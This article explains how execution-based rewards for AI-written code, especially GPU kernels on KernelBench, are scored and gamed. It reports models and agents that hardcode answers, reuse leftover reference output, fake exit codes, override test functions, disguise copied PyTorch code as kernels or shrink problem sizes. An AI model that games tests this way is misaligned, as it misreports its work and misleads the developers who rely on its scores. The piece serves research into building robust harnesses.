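# Reward hacking in execution-based code rewards: correctness checks, timeouts and speedup scoring

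## How running code produces a reward

An execution-based code reward is a score that a computer gives a program by running it. Developers use these scores to train language models that write code, and to choose among programs that a model has already written. In the simplest version, a program earns its reward by passing a set of tests. In a newer version, the program must produce the same output as a trusted implementation, and it earns more the faster it runs. Because nobody has to read the code, it is practical to compute the score many times during training. But the score covers only what the measuring software checks, so a program can sometimes get a high score without achieving what the reward's designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

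This kind of training emerged in 2022 for language models that write general-purpose code. That year, CompCoder rewarded code that compiled and punished code that did not, according to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023). *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran each program against unit tests, small checks that pair an input with the output it should produce. Its reward did not depend on speed and had four levels: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed any test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. Later systems such as B-Coder and RLEF kept this design and mainly changed the training method. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), still ranks execution as the most faithful reward for code generation wherever a compiler or tests can supply it.

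Correct code can still be slow. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng et al., 2026) cites a benchmark of optimisation tasks in real software repositories, on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of human experts' speedup. So developers began to include running time in the reward as well.

Much of that work concerns GPU kernels, functions that run in parallel on a graphics processor, such as a matrix multiplication. Writing kernels by hand is slow and difficult, and neural networks spend much of their running time in them. The standard set of tasks is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which contains 250 workloads written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole network architectures. A language model receives the PyTorch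 code and must return a faster replacement that does the same job, usually with custom code in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Ouyang and colleagues built KernelBench only for evaluation, but other groups soon trained models on it. One resulting paper, *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives its definitions in unusual detail, and its reward is the running example here.

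### From generated text to a number

In an invented example, a program must multiply a large matrix by a constant, add a bias and replace every negative entry with zero (an operation called ReLU). The PyTorch version, known as the reference implementation, does this in three steps that take 10 milliseconds in total. Each step reads the whole matrix from memory and writes it back. A language model writes a single kernel that does all the arithmetic in one pass, a technique called fusion. Software called the harness then compiles, runs, checks and times the kernel.

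The harness first extracts the code from the model's answer. CUDA-L1 prompts the model for a performance analysis, a description of the algorithm and then the code, and only the code goes on to the next step. In KernelBench, the code must define a class called ModelNew with the same interface as the original, so the harness can call both the same way. The compiler then either turns the code into something the GPU can run or rejects it.

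Next the harness runs the program. Li and colleagues call a kernel *executable* if it compiles, launches and finishes within 1000 times the runtime of the reference, which is 10 seconds for the invented task. They reason that anything slower defeats the purpose of a speed reward, though the choice of limit also affects which risks are worth taking for the model.

The harness then checks correctness by feeding the same random inputs to the candidate and the reference and comparing their outputs. The outputs rarely match to the last digit, because computers round decimal numbers and a fused kernel may round in a different order. The harness therefore accepts differences up to a limit called the tolerance. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* announcement gives an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01, which the lab describes as generous and chose to allow for changes of precision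 and alternative algorithms. For example, if the reference gives 0.731 for an entry and the candidate gives 0.729, the entry passes.

A test of this kind proves nothing about inputs it did not try. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs always agree, because, as Ouyang and colleagues explain, the problem is as hard as the halting problem. They settled on five random inputs per task, all of the same fixed shape. To check that five were enough, they ran 100 generated kernels on both five and 100 inputs. Of these, 17 did not compile, 10 crashed, 4 returned output of the wrong shape and 19 returned wrong values. The remaining 50 passed every test in both versions, and no kernel passed on some inputs while failing on others. This is decent evidence that five inputs are enough for kernels with ordinary mistakes, but little evidence that they are enough for a kernel that training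 has pushed towards passing the test by any means. Li and colleagues found five inputs too few. In CUDA-L1 a kernel is *correct* if it matches the reference on 1000 random inputs, and *successful* if it is both executable and correct.

A successful kernel goes on to timing. The harness runs the reference and the candidate on the same GPU, many times over, since a single measurement is unreliable. KernelBench runs each program three times to warm up the hardware and then averages 100 timed runs. CUDA-L1 alternates the two programs in random order for 30 minutes per candidate. The score from one such pair of runs is the speedup:

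reward = reference time / candidate time

The invented kernel takes 4 milliseconds and the reference takes 10, so the kernel's reward is 10/4 = 2.5. If it took 12.5 milliseconds, it would score 0.8, which is below the reference's score of 1 but still above zero. If it gave a wrong answer on even one of the 1000 inputs, it would score 0 at any speed. A rule that gives no credit for speed until every correctness test passes is called a correctness gate. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) describes nearly the same pipeline for its training runs on KernelBench. That pipeline inserts the code into a template, compiles it, tests it for equivalence, and computes the speedup from the median of several timings, with a reward of zero for incorrect code.

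The reference time is the numerator, so the reward depends on the baseline as much as on the candidate. If a different setting let the PyTorch version finish in 5 milliseconds, the same kernel would score 1.25. Benchmark designers disagree about what the baseline should be. KernelBench uses plain PyTorch. *FastKernels* (2026) measures against the kernels in leading inference frameworks, the software that companies use to serve models. Another successor, SOL-ExecBench, scores code against the chip's theoretical speed limit.

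Competitive programming, the other main setting for this research, needs a slightly different harness. A solution reads an input and prints an answer, so Chambon and colleagues use one set of tests for correctness and a second set, with much larger inputs, for speed. Thousands of people may have solved the same problem, so some versions of their reward rank the program's running time among those of human submissions, which together serve as the baseline.

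### KernelBench's fast_p

A reward scores one program. To compare models, Ouyang and colleagues needed a figure for a whole set of tasks that would not favour a model with a handful of very fast kernels over one with many correct but slow ones, or the reverse. Their metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the generated program is correct and its speedup is greater than a threshold p:

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1(program i is correct and speedup i > p)

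Here N is the number of tasks, and the term in the sum is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model attempts four tasks and produces three correct kernels, with speedups of 2.5, 1.1 and 0.8, and an incorrect one with a speedup of 6. Then fast_0, the share of correct programs, is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. The incorrect kernel scores 0 at every threshold. Most published results use fast_1, the share of tasks on which the model beat the baseline, but Ouyang and colleagues suggest thresholds below 1 for training, because even coming close to the speed of PyTorch's expert-written kernels is an achievement.

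In early 2025, the best models reached a fast_1 below 20% on average. By May 2026, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-5.5 at 52% on single operations, 65% on sequences and 32% on full architectures, counting the best of five attempts. These later results were measured against a faster baseline and with stricter correctness tests.

### From a number to a trained model

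Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to change the model's parameters, so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning and which CUDA-L1 also uses. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and the harness scores each one. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

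advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four kernels for the invented task, with rewards of 2.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 1.0 and the advantages are about +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or fragment of code) in the first kernel and lowers it for the last two, even though the third is correct but slow. Two other terms in the formula limit the size of each update and penalise drift from the model's starting point. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory that network would need. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on how a completion compares with the others in its group. Dividing by the standard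 deviation introduces biases, which matter when speed and correctness share one reward.

The same scores also guide methods that involve no training. In evolutionary search, a program shows a fixed model some of its earlier attempts with their scores and prompts it for a better one. Li and colleagues tried this with up to four high-scoring kernels at a time. DeepSeek-R1's mean speedup on the 250 tasks rose from 0.88 to 1.41, and the number of successful kernels rose from 179 to 248. Barnes used a simpler method, sampling 64 kernels per task and keeping the fastest correct one. That kernel beat the baseline on 18 of 20 tasks. Both methods select the highest scores, so a score that is too high by mistake is more likely to be selected than an accurate one.

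Leaderboards are vulnerable in the same way, and some groups adjust the harness before they trust a comparison. *The FM Agent* (2025) ran KernelBench with a tolerance of 0.0001, a hundred times tighter than the original, and raised the number of warm-up runs to 32. Two speedups reported on KernelBench may therefore come from rather different tests.

### Reward hacking and misscoring

A reward can be wrong because the program exploits the harness or because the harness incorrectly scores a program that does not. The first case is reward hacking, in which the reward comes by a route its designer did not want, whether or not the model intended it. The second is misscoring, which can result from timing noise or a weak test, for instance. KernelBench-Verified contains a clear example of each. In the reward hacking example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a ReLU kernel, and it wrote one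 that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The test inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the kernel passed every check and scored a speedup of 374.

The scoring error came from the baseline. KernelBench ran PyTorch without TF32, a mode that uses much faster circuits for matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA chips and can be switched on with one line of code. A kernel that did little more than call NVIDIA's own matrix library could therefore look much faster than PyTorch, although it only matched the speed practitioners already get. Such a kernel does real work and gives the right answer, but the comparison was unfair. With TF32 switched on and broader tests in place, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

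Either kind of error harms training through the group average. If the failed kernel in the earlier invented group of four is replaced with one that scores 20, the mean rises from 1.0 to 6.0. The legitimate kernel with a speedup of 2.5, previously the best in the group, now has an advantage of about −0.4, so the update makes it less likely. GRPO uses only the score, so the update is the same whether the 20 came from a trick or a temporary GPU glitch.

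Random timing errors affect good and bad kernels alike, so they partly cancel over many updates, though they make learning slower and less stable. An exploit raises the reward every time, so each update makes it more common. In an early version of CUDA-L1, about a third of the final kernels used the same loophole in the timer. Scoring errors that consistently go in one direction, like those from the slow baseline, don't cancel either, and they teach the model to favor whatever the comparison overrates most. Noise and exploits need separate fixes, because better measurement reduces noise but doesn't close a loophole, and banning one exploit doesn't make the timing more accurate.

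Chambon and colleagues write that timing noise, weak tests and credit for fast but wrong code, among other problems, "can corrupt the training signal". Their first experiment suggests that little of that signal may remain. When they added a bonus for lower average runtime to an ordinary pass/fail reward, the share of solutions that were both correct and as fast as the quickest 30% of human submissions rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

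## How wrong code passes the correctness check

Two programs can agree on every test input without being equivalent, which would require them to agree on every input they could ever receive. If a program is wrong on a fraction f of inputs, and the harness draws n test inputs independently, the program passes every test with probability

P(pass) = (1 − f)^n

A kernel that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes KernelBench's five tests about 95% of the time (0.99^5 ≈ 0.95), but it passes the 1000 tests in CUDA-L1 only about 0.004% of the time. Passing all five tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that a kernel is wrong on at most about 45% of inputs. Passing all 1000 lowers that limit to about 0.3%.

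A short test is even riskier during training, because the model gets many attempts. Suppose all 64 kernels in a GRPO group are wrong on half of inputs. Each has a 3% chance of passing five tests, so on average two pass by luck. The other 62 score zero, and the update reinforces the two that passed as if they were correct.

### Inputs that look alike

The fraction f in the formula refers to the inputs that the harness draws, which may differ from the inputs that matter in use. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returned its input unchanged. The test inputs were all positive, so f was zero, and raising the number of tests from five to a million would not have exposed the error. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler ReLU error, in which the kernel writes its result over its own input. The reference leaves the input intact, so the two programs differ only when the input contains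 a negative value.

Random inputs are also fairly similar to one another. One test input for a GPU kernel may contain a million independent draws from the same normal distribution, so every such input has nearly the same mean, spread and largest values. A kernel that mishandles a particular value will therefore fail on almost every input if that value is common, and pass on almost every input if it is very rare. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues found no kernel that passed on some inputs and failed on others when they increased the number of test inputs from five to 100.

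KernelMutate gives an idea of how much such tests miss. It tested 838 CUDA kernels that earlier projects, including CUDA-L1, had generated for KernelBench tasks, and 548 passed on five random inputs. Li, Song and colleagues then ran those 548 on a broader suite, with 21 kinds of input that vary magnitude, sign, sparsity and boundary values, and 136 of them, about one in four, failed on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Another 362 failed only on 16-bit inputs, but most of those kernels don't accept 16-bit data, and nobody had established that their publishers promised to support it. So 136 is the better count of wrong kernels, though it may be a little high because the suite treats any finite number as a valid input, whether or not a kernel's publisher did.

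Broader tests take longer, which matters when a harness scores thousands of kernels a day. KernelMutate includes a faster variant that scans the source code for patterns linked to known faults and picks its tests accordingly. It took 26% less time than the full suite and flagged the same 692 of the 838 kernels. But for 16 kernels that had passed on five draws, it found only a 16-bit failure and missed the 32-bit error that the full suite caught.

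Wrong code can also pass when every test uses the same input shape. A GPU kernel usually processes a row of numbers in fixed-size blocks, and the last block may be only partly full. Softmax turns a row into positive numbers that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each entry and dividing by the total. The kernel must fill any empty slots with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, so that they don't add to the total. If it fills them with 0 instead, each empty slot adds 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the faulty kernel returns 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3. If every test row fills its blocks exactly, there are no empty slots, so the faulty kernel returns the correct result for any input values and the tests miss the bug.

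*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a kernel with this bug. The kernel failed 13 of 30 cases with randomly chosen shapes but none of 10 with regular shapes, such as a row of 256. Sarkar planted the bug, following a documented pattern of model errors, so the result shows that testing at a fixed shape can miss it but not how often models make it. KernelBench tests each task at a single shape, and if that shape fills the blocks exactly, testing more random inputs at that shape would not expose the bug.

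Competitive programming has the same weakness. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems, kept some of each problem's tests hidden and looked for solutions that gamed the rest. One solution from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tried every permutation when the input was 3 or smaller and printed 0 for anything larger, on the guess, stated in a comment, that most large test cases had the answer 0. In three cases a heuristic from Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests. The hidden tests were a random sample of the original ones, so they had the same gaps. Hidden tests catch a program that has memorised particular answers, but they are much less effective against one that exploits a pattern across the whole set.

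The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's later *KernelBench v0.1* announcement describes an optional function that can draw test tensors from several distributions, including uniform, heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones. By default, each problem still uses the standard normal distribution, so a group that trains on the default settings is still testing on one kind of input.

The harnesses described so far all rely on tests, whereas a proof would cover every input. No general method exists for proving kernels correct, but people can often write a proof about one particular kernel and have software check it. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) does this using dependent types and separation logic, two techniques for stating exactly what a program may do with its data and memory.

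### Numerical tolerance

Even on a well-chosen input, the check accepts answers that are only close to the reference. The usual rule compares each entry a of the candidate's output with the matching entry b of the reference:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed difference from the reference value, and the relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance proportional to the size of that value. With both set to 0.01, as in the original KernelBench, an output can differ from a reference value of 0.731 by about 0.017, and from a reference value of 100 by 1.01.

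The absolute term lets wrong code pass when the correct outputs are small. A softmax over 16,384 entries must sum to 1, so its entries average 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. A kernel that returns zero everywhere is off by about 0.00006 on a typical entry, and the rule allows more than 0.01. Even the largest entries reach only a few thousandths when the inputs are normally distributed, so the zero kernel passes on every entry of every test. It also runs very fast because it does little more than write zeros.

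*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025) screened for this problem in the 200 KernelBench tasks that cover single operations and short sequences of operations. Softmax was one of nine tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The paper also flagged tasks whose output barely changed when the input did, since a kernel can pass those by returning a constant.

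A tighter tolerance helps only somewhat. *The FM Agent* used 0.0001, which still allows an error of 0.00006 on a typical softmax entry. A kernel that outputs all zeros fails at this tolerance, because about a sixth of the entries are larger than 0.0001 and every entry has to match. But a kernel that computed only those larger entries and wrote zero for the rest would pass.

KernelBench v0.1 took a different approach by changing the tasks so that their outputs would vary with the input and stay in the range where the tolerance makes sense. The evaluation organisation METR had re-examined the benchmark and removed 43 tasks, some because their outputs fell within the 0.01 noise floor and others because their outputs hardly varied with the random seed. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most of the affected tasks and replaced a few. For example, it removed multiplications that had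 shrunk outputs to almost nothing, and reordered a sequence in which a softmax came after a global average and so always returned 1. The announcement gives no new tolerance values. The lab also enlarged many tensors to make timing more reliable, but for softmax this conflicts with keeping outputs large enough for the tolerance, since a longer row has smaller entries.

Another option is to set the tolerance separately for each task. For *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA researchers ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measured how large an absolute tolerance it needed and added a 25% margin. Their harness also rejects an output of all zeros whenever the reference output is not trivial, which stops the zero softmax. A kernel that returned 0.00006 everywhere would get past that rule, so the check still depends mostly on the calibrated tolerance.

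Sarkar's planted bug in GELU, a common activation function, is weak evidence that benchmark tolerances are too loose. The bug leaves out a factor of one half. Sarkar reports that a conventional check passed it, along with his eight other planted bugs, and he attributes this to a tolerance larger than the error. But for an input of 1, the faulty kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, and KernelBench's tolerance would reject that. The shape-dependent softmax bug is much better evidence of a gap in benchmarks as people actually run them.

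### Computing in lower precision

A loose tolerance also lets a kernel compute less precisely. PyTorch's usual 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while the 16-bit format FP16 keeps about three. A kernel can convert its FP32 input to FP16, compute in that format and convert the result back to the expected type. This is often faster, because each number takes half the memory and recent GPUs have special circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication. Rounding 0.731 to FP16 introduces an error of at most about 0.0002, far below a tolerance of 0.01 but possibly above one of 0.0001.

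Whether lowering numerical precision counts as cheating is disputed. KernelBench's rules deliberately allow it as a legitimate optimisation. Lin and colleagues list it as "precision downgrade" among the reward hacks they observed, in the same category as tampering with the timer. However, they write that some problems do not need all 32 bits, so their harness permits lower precision if the input and output types match the specification and the result meets a tight tolerance.

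The disagreement is about whether the 32-bit format in a task is a requirement. If it is, a kernel that keeps only three digits is incorrect. But FP32 is also PyTorch's default, and many neural networks run well with less precision. If the task uses FP32 only because it is the default, the format is little indication of how much accuracy the user needs, and the tolerance has to define what is accurate enough. The exception in SOL-ExecBench therefore seems sensible, provided that the tolerance reflects what the task needs and was not chosen for convenience.

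Code that computes in FP16 can be accurate on ordinary inputs but overflow on large ones. The largest number FP16 can represent is 65,504, so squaring 300 gives infinity instead of 90,000. Many normalisation layers square their inputs. The usual tests draw inputs from a standard normal distribution, which almost never produces values above 6, so they would not reveal the problem, however tight the tolerance.

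The baseline's precision matters too. KernelBench-Verified switched on PyTorch's TF32 mode, which keeps only about as many significant digits as FP16. Allowing the baseline and the generated code the same precision keeps the comparison fair without banning a useful technique.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of a correctness check in this field came in February 2025, when Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and an evolutionary search to make them faster. Sakana AI reported that the system translated more than 90% of operations successfully and beat PyTorch's own version on about 75%. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations, including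 about 57 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. Sakana AI also published more than 17,000 of the kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could test them.

Within days, one user on X found that Sakana's system caused a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote that the original code had a subtle error. A copy of Sakana's reply on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, dated 22 February, credits a reader called @main_horse with helping to discover that the system had found a way to cheat. The company blamed "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that had let some kernels skip the correctness check. It apologised, said it had made the harness more robust and promised to revise the paper.

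Sakana had seen something similar before the launch. Halfacree reported at the time that the company had discarded some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Removing those results was evidently not enough. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores highest, so any remaining version of the exploit had a good chance of surviving to the final selection.

The KernelBench v0.1 announcement describes what is probably the same kind of exploit, a kernel that does no computation and returns an answer the reference left in memory. This can work because PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory and reuses it for the next request of a suitable size, usually without erasing it. Suppose the harness runs the reference for the invented task of scaling a matrix, adding a bias and applying ReLU. It copies the answer to the computer's main memory to compare later, then frees the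 GPU memory. When the candidate requests an empty output matrix of the same size, it gets the same block, which still contains the right answer. If the kernel returns the matrix without writing to it, the output matches the reference exactly and the kernel takes almost no time.

An empty kernel can pass the correctness check if its output is read from memory that still holds the reference's answer. Adding tests does not catch this, because the reference leaves a new answer in memory for each input, so the kernel passes 1000 tests as reliably as five. Tightening the tolerance does not catch it either, because the leftover answer matches the reference exactly.

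A checker can stop a candidate from reusing the reference's output by keeping that output where the candidate cannot read it. SOL-ExecBench computes the reference outputs separately and runs each submission in its own process, so the submission does not inherit memory the reference has just used. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen et al., 2026) also protects its KernelBench runs against the reuse of reference outputs and invalidates any kernel that attempts it. A simpler measure is to run the candidate before the reference on each new input, so that there is no correct output to copy yet.

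SOL-ExecBench eventually sends the reference outputs to the process that runs the submission. Preparing them separately stops a kernel from receiving them accidentally through memory allocation, but code that searches its own process might still find them. Sending the submission's output to a separate process for comparison would be safer, but it would require moving more data.

Leftover memory can also cause a harness to accept wrong code when nobody is deliberately exploiting it. Wafer, a company that works on GPU performance, describes a faulty kernel that read past the end of the fast memory available to it and used whatever was there. Wafer's harness now runs each kernel more than once and requires the outputs to match bit for bit, which exposes this fault because the stray values change between runs. This check would also reject some correct kernels that add numbers in a slightly different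 order each time, so that their outputs differ in the last digit. It would not catch the empty kernel if leftover memory gave that kernel the same correct answer on every run.

Sakana published its revised work in September 2025. Lange and colleagues introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several initial settings and input configurations. They also ran a new version of their optimiser on the 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. When they excluded the tasks they judged compromised (more than 80), the average fell to 1.49.

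Most of those tasks were excluded for reasons other than wrong output. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, one of the highlights of the original announcement, was excluded because the PyTorch version does the calculation inefficiently. A new kernel for it was 51 times faster and appears to give the right answer. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects slow baselines and tasks that allow trivial solutions as well as faults in the correctness check, so it doesn't measure how much of the speedup came from wrong code. It does show how much an average can depend on which tasks a benchmark includes.

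Robust-kbench also uses language models to review kernels before they run on the GPU. The reviewer for numerical errors was right 73% of the time on a balanced set of 30 kernels, where guessing would score 50%. That is accurate enough to save some GPU time by filtering out likely failures, but not to replace running the code.

### Tampering with the tests

The memory exploit leaves the comparison intact, but other programs interfere with it, and examples are much older than language models. GenProg, a program-repair system from the late 2000s, made random edits to faulty code and kept the versions that passed more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes several cases. In one, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order. Its repair always returned an empty list,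 which counts as sorted. In another, the tests compared a program's output with files that held the right answers. One candidate deleted those files, and because of how the tests handled a missing file, it and all the other candidates received perfect scores. When the researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

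GenProg found these loopholes through random edits and selection by score, without understanding the tests or intending to cheat. A language model can find them more directly because it has been trained on a great deal of test code and may be able to read the tests it has to pass.

One way for wrong code to pass is to fake the exit status, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means success, and a test runner normally returns another number if any test fails. Some harnesses check only this number. If the generated code runs in the same process as the tests, a single line can end the process with status 0 before any test runs, and the harness records a pass. A safer harness requires a separate result for every test and treats a missing result as a failure.

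The model's code can also replace the test function. Suppose a harness defines a function called run_tests, loads the model's code and then calls run_tests. In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one of the same name, so the model's code can include its own run_tests that checks nothing or only easy cases. A researcher could easily leave this hole by accident if they put the tests in setup code that runs first. The hole is easier to find when the prompt mentions the functions or files that the evaluation will use, as many realistic coding tasks do.

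A program can also pass the check by changing how equality is tested. Python lets programs define how their objects are compared with others, so a program can return an object that compares as equal to everything. SOL-ExecBench guards against this kind of substitution by accepting only genuine PyTorch tensors, not variants of them.

Coding agents have even more ways to pass the check with wrong code, because they can edit files and run commands. In EvilGenie, each agent could edit the problem, its own solution, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. It could write the expected answers into its solution, have the solution read them from the test file at run time, or change the tests. Gabor and colleagues saw agents hardcode answers and, more rarely, modify the test files. Google's Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test files after its solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute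 this to training that teaches the agent to clean up after itself and do not count it as reward hacking, though a harness that only checked for changed files would flag it.

Faulty tests can push an agent towards hardcoding answers. One EvilGenie problem asks for any pair of numbers that satisfies a condition, and for the input 1 there are infinitely many valid pairs, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. An honest solution will almost certainly be misscored as a failure, while a program that copies the expected answer from the test file passes. Agents hardcoded answers far more often on problems like this one. In training, such a problem would penalise honest solutions and reward the hack. Protecting the test files would not stop honest solutions from being penalised, so the problem has to be corrected or removed.

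For the rest, the most reliable defence is to keep the tests out of the program's reach. The harness can run the candidate in a separate process without access to the test files, pass it one input at a time and compare the output itself. This is harder for GPU code, because PyTorch normally loads a custom kernel into the same process that calls it. SOL-ExecBench isolates submissions from one another and, after a submission has run, checks whether certain critical functions are still at the same memory addresses. This check can detect that a function has been replaced only if the designers listed that function.

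## Correct output without the requested optimisation

A program can give the right answer on every input, in an accurately measured time, and still lack the optimisation that the designer wanted. In the invented matrix task, the designer wanted a new kernel, but the model can return the PyTorch code from its prompt. The output matches the reference because the same code produced it, and the speedup is about 1. More tests or a better timer would make no difference, because the reward already measures output and speed correctly but doesn't check whether the model wrote a new kernel.

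### Fake kernels

Programs like this often contain something that looks like a kernel. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, and identified six types of fake kernel. In all six, PyTorch does the actual computation, so the answer is correct and the program runs at roughly PyTorch's speed.

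A *baseline kernel* just calls PyTorch's own operator, such as its LSTM, a layer that processes sequences. A *forgotten kernel* is custom code that the program defines but never calls, so PyTorch produces the answer and the extra code adds no running time. A *ghost optimisation* puts the custom code in a branch that never runs. In one example, an extension is always missing, so the program always falls back to PyTorch's attention function.

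Other fakes do run custom code on the GPU. An *identity kernel* copies an output that PyTorch has already computed, which adds only the time of the copy. A *no-op kernel* adds zeros to a tensor or multiplies it by ones, which keeps the values correct but makes the program slightly slower. In the *unused output* type, a custom kernel does a real calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, but the program discards the result and returns PyTorch's instead.

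These disguises work because many harnesses require custom code as well as correct output, but check for it only superficially. Without that requirement, most of the disguises would be pointless, since plain PyTorch code would score as well or better. AutoTriton, an earlier model, was trained with no reward for code that lacked the marker declaring a Triton kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *DR. KERNEL* that about 10% of the released model's kernels for single operations were still hacks, such as kernels that the program never called.

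Tehrani and colleagues check whether the program can reach a kernel. Their software lists the kernels in the code, then starts at the class the harness calls and follows every name to the function or class it refers to. If none of these paths leads to a kernel, the reward is zero. This catches baseline calls and forgotten kernels. It would miss a ghost optimisation, because the kernel's name still appears in the dead branch, and an identity kernel, because that kernel does run. For such cases, they use GPT-5 as a judge, which compares the code with a list of known tricks and has an extra label for unfamiliar ones.

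Liu and colleagues' harness, KernelGym, records each Triton kernel that a generated program launches as it runs, and marks the program incorrect if it launches none. KernelGym tests programs in both training mode and evaluation mode, two settings of a PyTorch network, because one program skipped the real computation in training mode, the default. Over a training run with this check, the share of hacks on KernelBench's operator sequences fell from about 20% to 3%. The true share may be higher than 3%, because a launch record exposes forgotten kernels and ghost optimisations but not identity kernels.

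Some programs openly rely on the PyTorch code they were meant to replace. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write CUDA kernels for KernelBench. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often called PyTorch in one of three ways. It copied the reference code, wrapped a broken kernel in a try-except statement so that PyTorch took over when the kernel failed, or declared its class as a subclass of the reference with only "pass", a statement that does nothing, in the body, so that the class inherited the reference's code.

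Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any answer that contained "try", "except", "pass" or the PyTorch libraries torch.nn and torch.nn.functional, which hold ready-made layers and functions. They also switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. A weak model rarely writes a correct kernel, so the copies may be the only answers in a group with a positive reward. Training then reinforces them strongly because their reward is well above the group average.

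A program can also do correct work on a smaller problem. Each KernelBench task fixes values such as the batch size and the dimensions of a layer, and Li and colleagues found that code generated during CUDA-L1's training reduced them. Halving the batch in the invented task would roughly halve the running time, for a speedup of about 2 without a better kernel. Li and colleagues added a rule to the prompt that these values must stay unchanged. A prompt is a weak safeguard, though, and they concluded that prompting alone could not stop a different exploit, which targeted the timer. It is safer for the harness to set the sizes and check the shape of the output, because halving the batch also halves the number of outputs.

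### Why copying can pay better than trying

Under CUDA-L1's formula, a copy of the baseline earns a certain reward of about 1. Suppose that an honest rewrite reaches speedup s with probability q and otherwise scores 0. Its expected reward is q·s, so the rewrite is the better bet only if

q · s > 1

To do better than break even, the model must succeed more than half the time at a speedup of 2, and more than one time in five at a speedup of 5. Modest improvements are the hardest to justify, since a rewrite that is 20% faster must succeed more than 83% of the time.

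Many rewards also include a correctness bonus, which a copy receives too. The table compares four published formulas before any check for copies.

| Reward for a correct program | Copy (speedup 1) | Rewrite (speedup 2) | Success rate at which they break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| speedup (Li and colleagues, CUDA-L1) | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.3 + speedup (Baronio and colleagues) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 1 + speedup (Liu and colleagues, original reward) | 2 | 3 | 67% |
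| σ(speedup − 0.8) (Tehrani and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.77 | 72% |

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and so shrinks the advantage of a fast program. Tehrani and colleagues measure speedup against a compiled version of the PyTorch code, so a copy of the uncompiled code would usually earn slightly less than the table shows.

Training results fit this calculation, although none of these papers tests it directly. When Baronio and colleagues allowed only one attempt per task, the reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. They explain that many kernels scored 0 despite being one small fix away from working, while the correct ones were slow because the model avoided risky optimisations. Training GPT-5 raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat compiled PyTorch rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues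 attribute this partly to a reward that put little weight on speed.

The try-except fallback changes the odds. If every failure is a crash that PyTorch can take over from, the expected reward becomes

q · s + (1 − q) · 1

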